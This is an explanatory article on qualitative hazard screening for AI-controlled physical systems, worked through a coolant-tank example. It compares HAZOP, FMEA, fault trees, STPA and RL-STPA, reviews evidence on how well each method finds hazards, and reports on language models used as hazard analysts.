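# Screening AI-controlled physical systems for hazardous behaviours before quantitative safety analysis

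## What the screen is for, and the example used here

An AI-controlled physical system is a machine, vehicle or plant in which trained software sets what the equipment does next. It is a kind of cyber-physical system, which Gueuziec, Gallois and Boulanger describe in *Qualitative Reasoning and Cyber-Physical Systems* as physical elements under the control of a computational process. The parts form a loop. A sensor measures a quantity in the physical process, such as a temperature or the distance to the car in front. A learned controller, which is control software whose responses come from training rather than explicit rules, turns the measurement into a command. An actuator such as a motor, brake or valve carries out the command, the process responds, and the sensor measures the result.

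Controllers of this sort are already used close to industrial equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with agencies from six other countries, gives advice on AI in the hardware and software that run systems such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic systems. In CISA's hierarchy, sensors and actuators are at the lowest level and local controllers are one level up. Some modern devices at that second level run small pre-trained models to balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. Two of the AI problems listed in the guidance matter here. A model can lose accuracy on data unlike its training data, and engineers may find it hard to work out why it gave a particular output.

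A screen is an early, coarse analysis that lists the hazardous things an AI-controlled physical system might do, before any quantitative analysis. Safety engineers already do something similar, called preliminary hazard analysis. The UK Ministry of Defence wants it done as early as possible in a project to answer the question "What Hazards and Accidents might affect this system and how could they happen?" The answers inform the safety requirements. NASA engineers work from whatever exists at that point, such as system descriptions, diagrams, operational concepts and mishap data from similar systems. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) points out that starting early avoids expensive refits and late design changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which deals with safety arguments for the most advanced AI models, calls hazard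 identification iterative and lifelong. For a learned controller, that presumably means screening again after retraining.

*Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance on robots and other autonomous systems from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, has engineers list the hazards first and then determine how the system could cause them in both normal and deviant operation. Normal operation is easy to neglect. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects accidents in which no component failed. One was the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors in the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

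### The coolant tank

A small invented example can show most of what a screen does. A tank feeds coolant to a machine. The coolant level, h, is measured in metres from the bottom of the tank, and the rim is at 2.0 m. Coolant leaves through an outlet, faster when the level is higher, and enters through an inlet valve. A learned controller reads h and sets the valve, which it should close as the level rises. The level rises when inflow exceeds outflow and falls when inflow is less than outflow. The two hazards are that the tank overflows, or that it runs dry and leaves the machine without cooling.

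The word "should" needs care because the valve's response comes from training, not from a written rule. That response is probably sensible at levels that were common in the training data. But a well-run tank seldom gets near its rim, so the data may hold few examples from the region where a wrong command would do the most harm.

Early in the design, the engineers also lack most of the numbers. They may not yet have chosen the valve, measured the outlet or finished training the controller. But they know a few orderings: the rim is above the bottom, outflow increases with level, and inflow is supposed to decrease with level.

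### Why screen before simulating

In quantitative analysis, an engineer gives every constant a value and picks a starting level, and a program computes the level h from one instant to the next. Qualitative analysis, which comes first, keeps only orderings, signs and directions of change. It might describe the tank at some moment as "between bottom and rim, and rising", which is much less information than the quantitative analysis gives.

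Part of the reason to screen qualitatively first is the amount of computation that numerical analysis can take. A numerical run holds for only one set of values. If four quantities in the tank are uncertain and the engineer tries ten values of each, that makes 10,000 runs, and six quantities make a million. That many runs is still manageable for a tank, but not when each one needs a detailed simulation of a vehicle in traffic. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that the high-fidelity simulators on which search methods rely can require more computation than is feasible. Gueuziec and colleagues describe a qualitative trajectory as standing for a whole family of numerical ones. Qualitative trajectories give up precision to gain this generality.

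Medimegh, Pierron and Boulanger (2018), in *A New Qualitative language for Qualitative Simulation*, observe that missing values rule out numerical simulation in the first design steps, when designers already have to make decisions that depend on how the system behaves. Some behaviour can be predicted without numbers. In their example, an object dropped in a gravitational field falls, and predicting this requires neither its mass nor an equation. They concede that results are less precise when the analyst works without the differential equations, which give each quantity's rate of change.

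The remaining reason is that simulations cover only the cases that are run. Engineers who simulate the tank from ten starting levels learn only about those ten levels. They no longer need to pick the cases by hand, though. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews many algorithms that search for disturbances that make a simulated system fail. These algorithms are called "black-box" because they only feed inputs to the system and observe its outputs.

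Automated search is much better than a hand-made list of cases, but it can still miss failures. A failure is a sequence of events over time, so the number of candidates grows combinatorially. Corso and colleagues write that proving the absence of failures by sampling may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. They add that engineers often apply these methods late, to mature systems in which failures are extremely rare. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes another drawback: searches for individual failures tend to converge on one of them, perhaps the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Elimelech (2026) calls finding failing inputs a great challenge, especially when the controller is well trained.

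Formal verification is another route to completeness. It proves mathematically that no disturbance leads to a failure, but it needs a model of how the system works internally and has trouble with large systems. Corso and colleagues report that engineers can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too big to verify this way. A tank controller could well be small enough, though the network that drives a car probably is not.

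The screen does not replace simulation. In *A Qualitative Pilot for Complex Systems Simulation*, Gueuziec, Gallois and Boulanger start from much the same complaints (expensive simulations, uncertain parameters, and unwanted behaviours that are hard to find). They propose first using a coarse qualitative model to identify the categories of possible behaviour, then using it to supervise the numerical model.

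### What counts as a hazard and as a behaviour

A hazard here, following Leveson and Thomas, is a system state that can lead to harm under worst-case environmental conditions. A tank about to overflow is a hazard even if the floor around it is empty today, because someone may be standing there tomorrow. A stuck valve is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn in their handbook against mixing the two, because a list that starts from component faults makes less obvious causes easy to overlook. Coolant in the tank is not a hazard either, although an overflow requires it, because the tank must hold coolant to do its work.

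*Clear, Compelling Arguments* instead defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which might include the coolant itself. Neither usage is wrong, but the definition by states suits a screen better, because checking whether any predicted behaviour passes through a given state is a less vague task than checking for a "source".

A behaviour is a sequence of qualitative states through which the system may pass. "The level starts low, rises, and comes to rest below the rim" is one behaviour. It covers both a tank that settles at 1.2 m within a minute and one that rises to 1.9 m over a day. Medimegh and colleagues call a qualitative behaviour an equivalence class, a mathematical term that here means the set of all detailed histories that look the same at the chosen coarseness.

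### Missed, impossible and undecided hazards

A screen can miss a hazard, report a hazard that cannot occur, or leave a hazard undecided. People easily confuse these failings, partly because the last two both appear in the list as "overflow: possible".

In the undecided case, the engineers know that inflow decreases and outflow increases as the level rises. A filling tank overflows if inflow still exceeds outflow at 2.0 m, but the level settles below the rim if inflow is smaller by then. Both outcomes are consistent with what the engineers know, so "possible" is the correct entry, and further analysis of the same information cannot give a more definite one.

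Gueuziec and colleagues meet the same difficulty in the Brusselator, a standard model of an oscillating chemical reaction with two concentrations x and y and two positive constants a and b:

dx/dt = 1 − (b + 1)x + ax²y

dy/dt = bx − ax²y

The signs alone are enough to establish that the concentrations circle around an equilibrium, but not whether the circling dies out or goes on. That depends on how b compares with 1 + a, which the signs do not determine. By a textbook stability calculation, circling near the equilibrium dies out if b is smaller than 1 + a and grows if b is larger.

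The list may also include a hazard that cannot occur. Suppose that the supply pressure is steady, the valve setting depends only on the current level, and the valve moves instantly. Suppose also that in one listed behaviour the level climbs past 1.0 m, falls back below it, then climbs again until the tank overflows. This behaviour is spurious, because no tank that fits the description can produce it. At 1.0 m the valve always has the same setting and the outlet always passes the same flow, so at that height the level either always rises, always falls or always stands still. Once the level has risen through 1.0 m, it cannot fall back below that height. This argument does not depend on numbers or on the controller being a good one.

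Real valves take time to close, though. While the valve is closing, the level can overshoot its resting height and then drop back. The actual plant can therefore show the rise and fall that was impossible with an instant valve, and if the resting height is just below the rim, the first overshoot may spill coolant. A result of "impossible" applies only to systems that match the description, so an analyst who assumed an instant valve, found that the level comes to rest at a safe height and crossed overflow off the list has missed a hazard.

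A measurement can settle an undecided hazard, and closer reasoning about the same description can remove a spurious one, but neither can recover a hazard that the description excludes. Dismissing an undecided hazard as a "false alarm" is therefore a serious mistake, because it can turn a possible hazard into a missed one.

These failings come from two kinds of ignorance. One is parameter uncertainty, which means that engineers know the form of the equations but know some of the constants only roughly or not at all. Johansson's *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* defines it similarly. In the tank, engineers may know that outflow increases with level but not how steeply.

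Unmodelled dynamics are physical effects that a model's equations leave out. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, companion material to a textbook on feedback systems, gives lack of knowledge and the wish for a simple model as the reasons for omitting them. The valve's lag is one such effect. If an equation assumes that the valve moves instantly, adjusting its constants cannot restore the lag.

### Two kinds of screen

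The list can come from a team analysis or a computed enumeration. In a team analysis, people who know the plant examine it using a structured set of questions; STPA and HAZOP are the best-known procedures. In a computed enumeration, such as qualitative simulation, a program works out every behaviour that a qualitative model allows. The team can draw on experience that nobody has put into a model, such as knowing that valves lag, but it can also forget a case. The program includes every case the model allows if it works correctly, but it uses only the information in the model.

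Engineers can therefore use them in sequence, though the boundary between them is not sharp. *FSTPA-I* turns the hazard-identification step of STPA into a formal procedure, so that software can do part of the work once an engineer has specified the state variables, the timing of control actions and the safety constraints. It assumes that each variable takes only a limited set of separate values, which is usual early in design. For the tank, the team would name overflow and running dry as the states to look for and describe what it knows about the valve, the outlet and the controller. The program would then list the behaviours that reach those states, and the team would review the list and ask which behaviours the model could not represent.

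## Listing hazards and unsafe control actions with a team

A team that lists hazards without a structured method will probably name the ones its members have seen before. The questions in a structured method can help them find others. These questions are about process variables such as level and flow in a HAZOP, components that may fail in an FMEA, and commands that a controller may give in STPA.

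### HAZOP

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, dates from the 1960s. It began in chemical plants, and engineers later extended it to software and complex operations (Rausand, 2005). *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual HAZOP team as five or six analysts from several disciplines under a leader.

The team first divides the plant into sections called nodes, such as a vessel or a length of pipe, and states what each node should do. It then combines one variable at a time with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Each combination that makes physical sense is a deviation. For each one, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards are enough, and writes down any action needed.

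For the tank, "more inflow" might come from a jump in supply pressure and lead to an overflow. "Less outflow" might come from a partly blocked outlet, which would raise the level and also leave the machine short of coolant. "Reverse inflow" means coolant running back into the supply pipe when the supply pressure drops. If the inlet is below the surface, this could drain the tank while the valve is wide open, and few people would think of it without the guide word. "More level" then leads the team back to overflow, so a cause that it missed under "less outflow" gets a second chance. (Some software automates part of this by tracing deviations through a model of the plant.)

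A team that reviews one node at a time can miss events that affect several nodes at once. Primatech, a process-safety vendor, recommends adding "global nodes" that represent the whole process, so that the team also considers events such as flooding or a loss of electric power. A power cut at the tank might disable both the sensor and the valve, but a team reviewing each separately could easily assume that the other still works.

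A HAZOP also needs a fairly complete design, because the team examines individual pipes and valves. *HIPAP 8* (2011), guidance for hazardous industry from the New South Wales Department of Planning, places the HAZOP at the detail design stage, well after the preliminary hazard analysis. That is late for a screen meant to influence the design.

### FMEA and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. In the five steps described by Sulaman and colleagues, analysts divide the system into components, state each component's function, list how it can fail with the causes and effects of each failure, rate the risk, and specify countermeasures. For the tank, one row might be "level sensor stuck at 1.0 m". The controller would keep the valve at the setting for 1.0 m whatever the real level was, and the tank could overflow or run dry.

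Sulaman and colleagues rate risk by scoring severity, probability of occurrence and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores, which gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 125. This number can mislead, because a catastrophic but very rare failure (5 × 1) gets the same result as a trivial but very common one (1 × 5) when their detectability scores are equal. On their detectability scale, 5 means that existing controls are very likely to catch the cause, so a failure that is easy to catch gets a higher risk number. FMEA teams usually score detectability the other way round, so anyone who borrows a scale should check its direction.

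FMEA considers one cause at a time, so it can miss an accident that needs two causes together. Analysts often use fault tree analysis (FTA) for those accidents. They put a known hazard at the top of a diagram and trace the events that could produce it down to basic events, joining them with "and" and "or". The smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the hazard are called minimal cut sets. For example, a valve stuck wide open might overflow the tank by itself, which would make it a cut set of one event. High supply pressure and a partly blocked outlet might each be harmless alone but overflow the tank together, so the pair would also be a cut set. Because a fault tree starts from a known hazard, it's of little help in finding new ones.

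### STPA on the tank

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, which for the tank are damage to the machine from lack of cooling, and injury or damage from spilled coolant. It then names the hazards that can lead to those losses, which are the overflow and the dry tank. The team turns each hazard into a constraint: the level must stay below 2.0 m and above the bottom.

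Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram showing what each controller commands and what feedback it uses. For the tank, this is a single loop of controller, valve, tank and level sensor. If an operator can override the valve, the team adds the operator as a second controller.

For each command, the team then asks when it would be hazardous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table shows the answers for the command to close the valve.

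| Type | Unsafe control action | Context that makes it hazardous | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller does not command the valve to close | The level is at 1.9 m and inflow exceeds outflow | Overflow |
| Given | The controller commands the valve to close | The level is already near the bottom and the machine is drawing coolant | Tank runs dry |
| Mistimed | The controller commands the valve to close too late | The level is rising so fast that the coolant entering while the valve moves is enough to reach the rim | Overflow |
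| Kept up too long | The controller closes the valve correctly near the rim, then holds it closed | The level has since dropped to near the bottom | Tank runs dry |

The context matters most, because the controller should close the valve at 1.9 m, but the same command near the bottom is a hazard. Whether a command is mistimed also depends on how quickly the valve moves, so whoever fills in this row has to consider the valve's lag, which the analyst in the previous section forgot. The command to open the valve needs the same four questions, which makes eight for this controller.

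In the last stage, the team looks for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller might close the valve too late because the sensor's reading lags behind the real level, or because the supply pressure is higher than it ever was during training. The team also considers cases where the controller gives the right command but the plant does not carry it out, for instance because the valve sticks. The team then turns each finding into a requirement, for example that the controller must begin to close the valve early enough for the level to stay below 2.0 m while the valve is moving.

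### What changes when the controller is learned

Guide words describe deviations from intended behaviour, so a team must first know what is intended. Engineers want the level to stay between bottom and rim whatever controls the valve, but the intended output of the controller is harder to state. If a written rule required the valve to be fully shut at 1.9 m, the team could ask what happens when it shuts later or not at all. A learned controller has no such rule, and nobody knows its output at 1.9 m, a level its training data may hardly cover, until someone tests it.

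FMEA has a related problem. Sulaman and colleagues point out that software components often behave incorrectly rather than fail in the traditional sense. A row that reads "controller: wrong output" applies to any neural network and doesn't help the team predict when the output will be wrong.

STPA works better, at least for listing unsafe control actions. Withholding the close command at 1.9 m while the level rises is hazardous whether the controller is ten lines of code or a large network, so the team doesn't need to know how the controller works. Loss scenarios are harder to identify for a trained network. An engineer can trace written code back from a bad command to the condition that triggers it, but generally has to vary a network's inputs and observe what it does. The possible causes also include the training, such as which levels the data covered, how heavily an overflow was penalised,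 and whether the simulated valve was faster than the real one.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy accepts HAZOP for robots and autonomous systems but warns that it may need extra guide words, and that engineers may need simulation to explore the systems' behaviour fully. It also notes that odd behaviour that is harmless in itself may provoke a dangerous reaction from a person or another machine. For example, if the tank's valve keeps twitching for no visible reason, an operator may take over by hand at a bad moment.

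### RL-STPA

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt STPA to reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. (A similarly named method, STPA-RL, does the reverse and uses reinforcement learning to help an ordinary STPA find loss scenarios.)

They keep the first step, which defines losses and hazards, unchanged. The control structure changes most, because a network that turns observations directly into actions has no internal parts that an analyst could draw. Instead, they divide the mission into phases, train the controller on the whole mission, and test it on each phase separately. They then write unsafe control actions for each phase in terms of behaviours, such as "avoid the obstacle", rather than individual motor commands.

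Experiments replace much of the reasoning about loss scenarios. The engineers disturb the simulation over a grid of values and look for runs that go wrong. Proposed disturbances include sensor noise, blockage of up to half the field of view, actuator delays of up to five time steps, wind and fog. The engineers use the results to limit where the machine may operate or to change its training, then repeat the cycle.

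Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery drone in a forest. They trained the drone for 20 million time steps, and it had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. They report results for one of the drone's three phases, flying round an obstacle. The four unsafe control actions for this phase were failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding one too late, not avoiding one strongly enough, and swerving when there was no obstacle.

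With one tree in the way, the drone succeeded on every flight in still air and in a wind of 2.25 m/s. Success fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded on 90% of flights. They attributed the failures mainly to avoidance that was too weak or too strong. Their fourth unsafe control action covers only avoidance that is too weak, so the experiment showed that the table should also have included avoidance that is too strong.

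They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles that don't vary in size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with their own list of hazards. The first hazard listed is coming too close to an obstacle, and the drone did so in still air, on flights that all counted as successes. They also recorded only twenty flights for the still-air test, and even twenty successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

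Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. It cannot guarantee that it finds every loss scenario, people still have to choose the phases by hand, and the tests show which conditions go with failures but not why the network fails. Thorough testing takes a lot of computation, and a real drone may fail in ways that the simulator cannot reproduce. They also added wind and a penalty for near passes to the training, but leave the results to later work. They did not compare RL-STPA with a standard evaluation, so their suggestion that it can reveal what standard evaluations miss is plausible but untested. The grid also contains only disturbances that somebody thought of, and the tests revealed the drone's trouble with wind because wind was included.

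### A robot that holds patients

A second application from 2026 combines guide words with STPA to study MammoBot, a prototype robot with two arms. The robot supports patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays, when staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) first drew the procedure as an eight-stage diagram with help from radiographers, roboticists and people with limited mobility.

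The analysts applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer-based systems, to this diagram. Its five guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value, where "commission" means that the robot does something nobody asked for. These suit a robot better than "more" and "less", but at steps where the software only makes a yes-or-no decision, the analysts found that "early" and "late" usually meant a wrong or missing decision, so they used the other words. They then used STPA for unsafe actions by people, and treated the radiographer's mistakes separately from the patient's. For example, a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture is stable, or a patient might move before the robot has returned to its rest position.

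Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread signals, with no failed component. The analysis led to changes in the requirements. For example, one of the original 19 required the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands within a second, which is dangerous if the patient is not ready. The revised version makes the robot wait until it has finished initialising, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies only after that. New requirements include a pause for the patient to settle after each change of posture.

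Stefanakos and colleagues deliberately used STPA only for human actions and SHARD for technical faults. The case therefore shows how to divide an analysis between the two methods, but not which one identifies more hazards. Stefanakos and colleagues also warn that a SHARD analysis is much less useful if the finished system differs from its design. This is a serious limitation for a learned controller, because a design document can specify the training but not every resulting response.

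### How much do these methods find?

Nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards, so researchers cannot count how many a method missed. They usually compare the method with others.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven, and each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task. Each group handed in a joint list of software safety requirements.

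| Method | Mean share of reported requirements | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant for every pair of methods, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.044. STPA took significantly longer than the other two, but dividing the share of requirements by the time still puts it ahead, about 10% above FMEA.

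Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first of these measures "recall", which normally means the share of all the real items that a method finds. Since no true list of requirements existed, they divided by the total number that the three methods reported. The three averages add up to 100%, which should happen only if no two methods found the same requirement or if duplicates were counted separately. So the figure is closer to each method's share of the combined output. It shows that the students wrote down more requirements with STPA, not that they found 44% of all the real ones. The comparison also rests on only nine group reports, three for each method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis.

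Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. They carried out an FMEA and compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system. Sulaman reported 14 inadequate control commands or events from the first step of that STPA in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*.

The two studies may not conflict much. The FMEA of the braking system covered much more than broken parts. The causes it listed included interface errors, signalling between hardware and software, and real-time constraints. An experienced analyst who reads "failure" this broadly can probably find much of what STPA finds, while a student following the FMEA template may not. But the braking study was qualitative and covered only one system, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the people who used it.

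Other comparisons favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours it over functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways a system's functions can fail. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a case study of an aircraft wheel brake in which STPA identified hazards that the usual aviation process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and human factors. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, led that study, so it is weaker evidence than an independent study.

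### Checking HAZOP against what happened later

A plant's later history is a better test of a hazard analysis than comparison with another method, because it can reveal hazards that no analyst listed. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, used this approach at Denmark's Risø laboratory to examine how complete a risk analysis procedure was during a chemical plant's construction and operation. He argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. However, one plant over a few years is a small sample, and the worst accidents are too rare to show up in it.

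*Comparing PHA Review Techniques* compares real HAZOP reviews from the oil and gas industry with a fresh "cold eyes" what-if examination. (PHA, or process hazard analysis, is the general name for such reviews.) It also cites findings from incidents and disasters that review teams do not recognise every hazard. A second review that finds hazards the first missed may still have missed others.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led many thousands of HAZOPs, is more confident. It claims that when the conditions are right, the accidents that do occur can be found in the HAZOP report. These conditions include an experienced leader, expert team members, up-to-date drawings and separate analyses of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. But the company is describing its own work, and its claim is difficult to refute because after nearly any missed accident, somebody can point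 to a condition the team did not meet. Finding an accident in a long report afterwards is also much easier than picking it out beforehand.

Its practical advice is still good. The consultancy says that teams usually miss hazards when the client declines a separate HAZOP of phases such as start-up. These phases are more worrying with a learned controller, because data from normal running may include nothing like an empty tank filling for the first time.

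Accident records are a biased sample for judging a HAZOP. If the team finds a hazard and engineers remove it, that hazard causes no accident, so recorded accidents come disproportionately from hazards that the team missed or that nobody fixed. The records can therefore make a HAZOP look worse than it was, or better if a hazard the team missed has not yet caused an accident.

Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both. The first team caught 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If its 20 hazards are also two thirds of the total, there are about 30. The teams found 25 different hazards, so about five are still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Teams with the same training and drawings may well overlook the same hazards, and then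 the true number is higher.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can produce a hazard table in minutes, so teams may want to use one as an extra analyst. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,000 hazard analyses that certified safety engineers had produced in workshops for real car projects. The models had to describe the hazardous event in each driving situation, identify who was at risk, and then rate severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). A standard lookup table turns these ratings into a risk class, which determines how strict the later safety requirements are.

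The models were much better at describing than at rating. Their best score for the risk class was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights every class equally. A simple set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, beating five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The rules beat 13 of the 18 on controllability.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first increased how often they wrongly put hazards in the lowest class, which needs no special safety measures, from 14.9% to 41.0% of cases. On this evidence, answers with written reasoning deserve less trust, although several paragraphs of careful-looking argument might lead an engineer to trust them more.

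Wu and colleagues conclude that models often produce plausible accounts of hazards, but their scores suggest that "plausible" should be read narrowly. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of events was only 0.200 out of 1. They often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. Some of these mismatches may be due to the test itself. In one published example, the expert's answer mentions a downhill road, but there is no slope in the situation as printed.

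The benchmark is also narrower than its name might suggest, because every case concerns the same malfunction, unintended drive force, and the models are told what it is. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can find a hazard that nobody has mentioned, which is the most important ability for screening.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that deals with one kind of omission. The program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the language model must either fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. For the tank's controller, the program would create the eight slots mentioned earlier, and the model could not skip any of them.

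This is a limited guarantee, because the language model also writes the control structure from which the program makes the slots. If the model leaves out the operator's override, the program makes no slots for the operator. A filled slot may also be wrong. In tests with models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Even a long list may be incomplete, and somebody has to read all of it.

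Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. They warn that, without safeguards, such tools may cite safety standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, and leave no record of which prompt produced which result. Comparing several models is a sensible precaution but is not straightforward. An early version of their comparison showed total disagreement between models only because the models had used different names for the same controllers.

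Given this evidence, a language model is best used to suggest entries after the team has made its own list. A team that sees the model's list first may check those entries and not look for others. People should continue to assign the ratings for now.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on how much of the design exists and where the danger is likely to come from. STPA needs only the losses and a sketch of the control loop, so a team can begin it early. It suits systems in which software and people give the commands, but it is time-consuming, at least for beginners. HAZOP suits a plant with flows, pressures and levels once detailed drawings exist. FMEA suits hardware with failure modes that engineers know from experience, such as sensors and valves. A fault tree helps when a known hazard may need several causes at once. The tests in RL-STPA require a trained controller.

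For the tank, a team could do the STPA as soon as it decides to have a learned controller set the valve. An FMEA of the sensor and valve makes sense once those parts are chosen, and a HAZOP once the pipework is drawn. After training, the engineers can test the controller at levels near the rim and near the bottom, with a slow valve and a noisy sensor, and go back to the STPA table if its commands are unsafe in a context missing from the table. If there is time for only one of these analyses before the design is fixed, it should probably be the STPA, since the controller is the part the engineers understand least.

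## Describing the plant and the AI controller without exact numbers

Once the team has named overflow and running dry as the states to look for, a program can work out whether the tank might reach them. The program needs a qualitative model, in which the engineers write down what they know without inventing the missing numbers.

*Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 2001) explains how to write such models for QSIM, Kuipers's program for computing behaviours. QSIM is the most widely used of the three classic methods reviewed in *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems* (de Jong, 2004).

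### Landmarks and directions of change

For each variable, the engineers list in order the values that matter, which are called landmarks. The level's landmarks are the bottom and the rim, and the valve opening's are shut and fully open. The engineers know that the rim is at 2.0 m, but the model uses only the fact that it is above the bottom.

At any moment a variable is either at a landmark or between two neighbouring ones, and it is rising, steady or falling. The level can be at the bottom, at the rim or in between, and each position can be combined with any of the three directions, so there are only nine possible descriptions. Engineers can add landmarks if they need finer distinctions, but each one increases the number of states the program must check.

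### Writing the tank as constraints

Constraints connect the variables. The main types are sum, product, derivative, "rises with" and "falls with", and there is also one for a quantity that stays constant. Each constraint covers a single step of arithmetic, so engineers have to split a longer equation and name the intermediate results. De Jong does this for a tank with a constant inflow by naming the outflow and the net flow. The coolant tank needs six constraints:

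| Constraint | Type | What the engineers assume by writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Level rises with the volume of coolant, and both reach zero together | Rises with | The tank can have any shape in which more coolant means a higher level |
| Outflow rises with level, and both reach zero together | Rises with | The outlet does not clog |
| Valve opening falls with level | Falls with | The learned controller closes the valve as the tank fills, and the valve moves instantly |
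| Inflow rises with valve opening, and is zero when the valve is shut | Rises with | Supply pressure is steady and the valve does not leak |
| Inflow = outflow + net flow | Sum | Nothing, since this only defines net flow |
| Net flow is the rate of change of volume | Derivative | Coolant enters only through the valve and leaves only through the outlet |

The remarks about zero give what Kuipers calls corresponding values, landmarks that the engineers know occur together. Without them, the model would allow an empty tank to have an outflow.

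The engineers don't need to multiply variables in the tank model while the supply pressure is steady. If the pressure could change, they might write inflow as the valve opening times the flow through a fully open valve at that pressure. If they doubted that formula, they could use a looser constraint in which inflow rises with both opening and pressure.

"Rises with" and "falls with" do not allow flat stretches, so a controller that keeps the valve fully open at every level below 0.5 m breaks the third constraint, even though this behaviour is sensible.

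Sums are the main source of vagueness. Net flow is inflow minus outflow, so when both are positive, net flow can be positive, zero or negative. De Jong's rules for sums keep all three possibilities, which is why overflow was undecided in the first section.

Sometimes a quantity is undecided only because of how the engineers split an equation. In one of de Jong's examples, the force of a spring depends on x − x³, where x is the displacement. This difference is negative when x is greater than 1. But a program that treats x and x³ as separate positive quantities cannot determine which is larger, so it keeps negative, zero and positive as possible signs. If the engineers write the same expression as x(1 − x²), with 1 as a landmark, the program gets the right sign. A different split is therefore worth trying before accepting that a quantity is undecided.

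### One model for infinitely many equations

The second constraint holds if outflow is proportional to the level, or to its square root, or follows any other rising curve that starts at zero. The shape of the tank, the controller and the valve can vary in the same way. Each choice of curves gives a different exact equation for the volume, and the six constraints cover them all. De Jong cites a theorem behind this, which shows that engineers can translate any ordinary differential equation into constraints that all its solutions satisfy. The 10,000 numerical runs in the first section would try only 10,000 sets of constants in one fixed formula.

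The family of tanks is infinite, but it does not include every tank. Kuipers points out that a model embodies a "closed world assumption", meaning it excludes anything the engineers did not put into it. For example, no tank in this family has a valve that takes time to close. The third column of the table is therefore worth keeping with the results, because whenever the program rules out a behaviour, that conclusion depends on every entry in the column.

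The model also represents very different systems in the same way. Gueuziec (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *Qualitative reasoning and complex systems design* that a quantity growing in proportion to y looks the same as one growing in proportion to y² when y is positive.

### Signed directed graphs

A signed directed graph is simpler still. Each variable is a point, with an arrow to each variable it affects. The arrow has a plus sign if an increase in the first variable raises the second, and a minus sign if the increase lowers the second. In the tank, a plus arrow runs from inflow to level and a minus arrow from outflow to level. A controller that works as intended adds a minus arrow from level to valve opening. The engineers then link each fault or hazard to the matching deviation, such as "outlet blocked" to lower outflow and "overflow" to higher level. A program can find out how a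 fault could lead to a hazard just by looking for a path between them.

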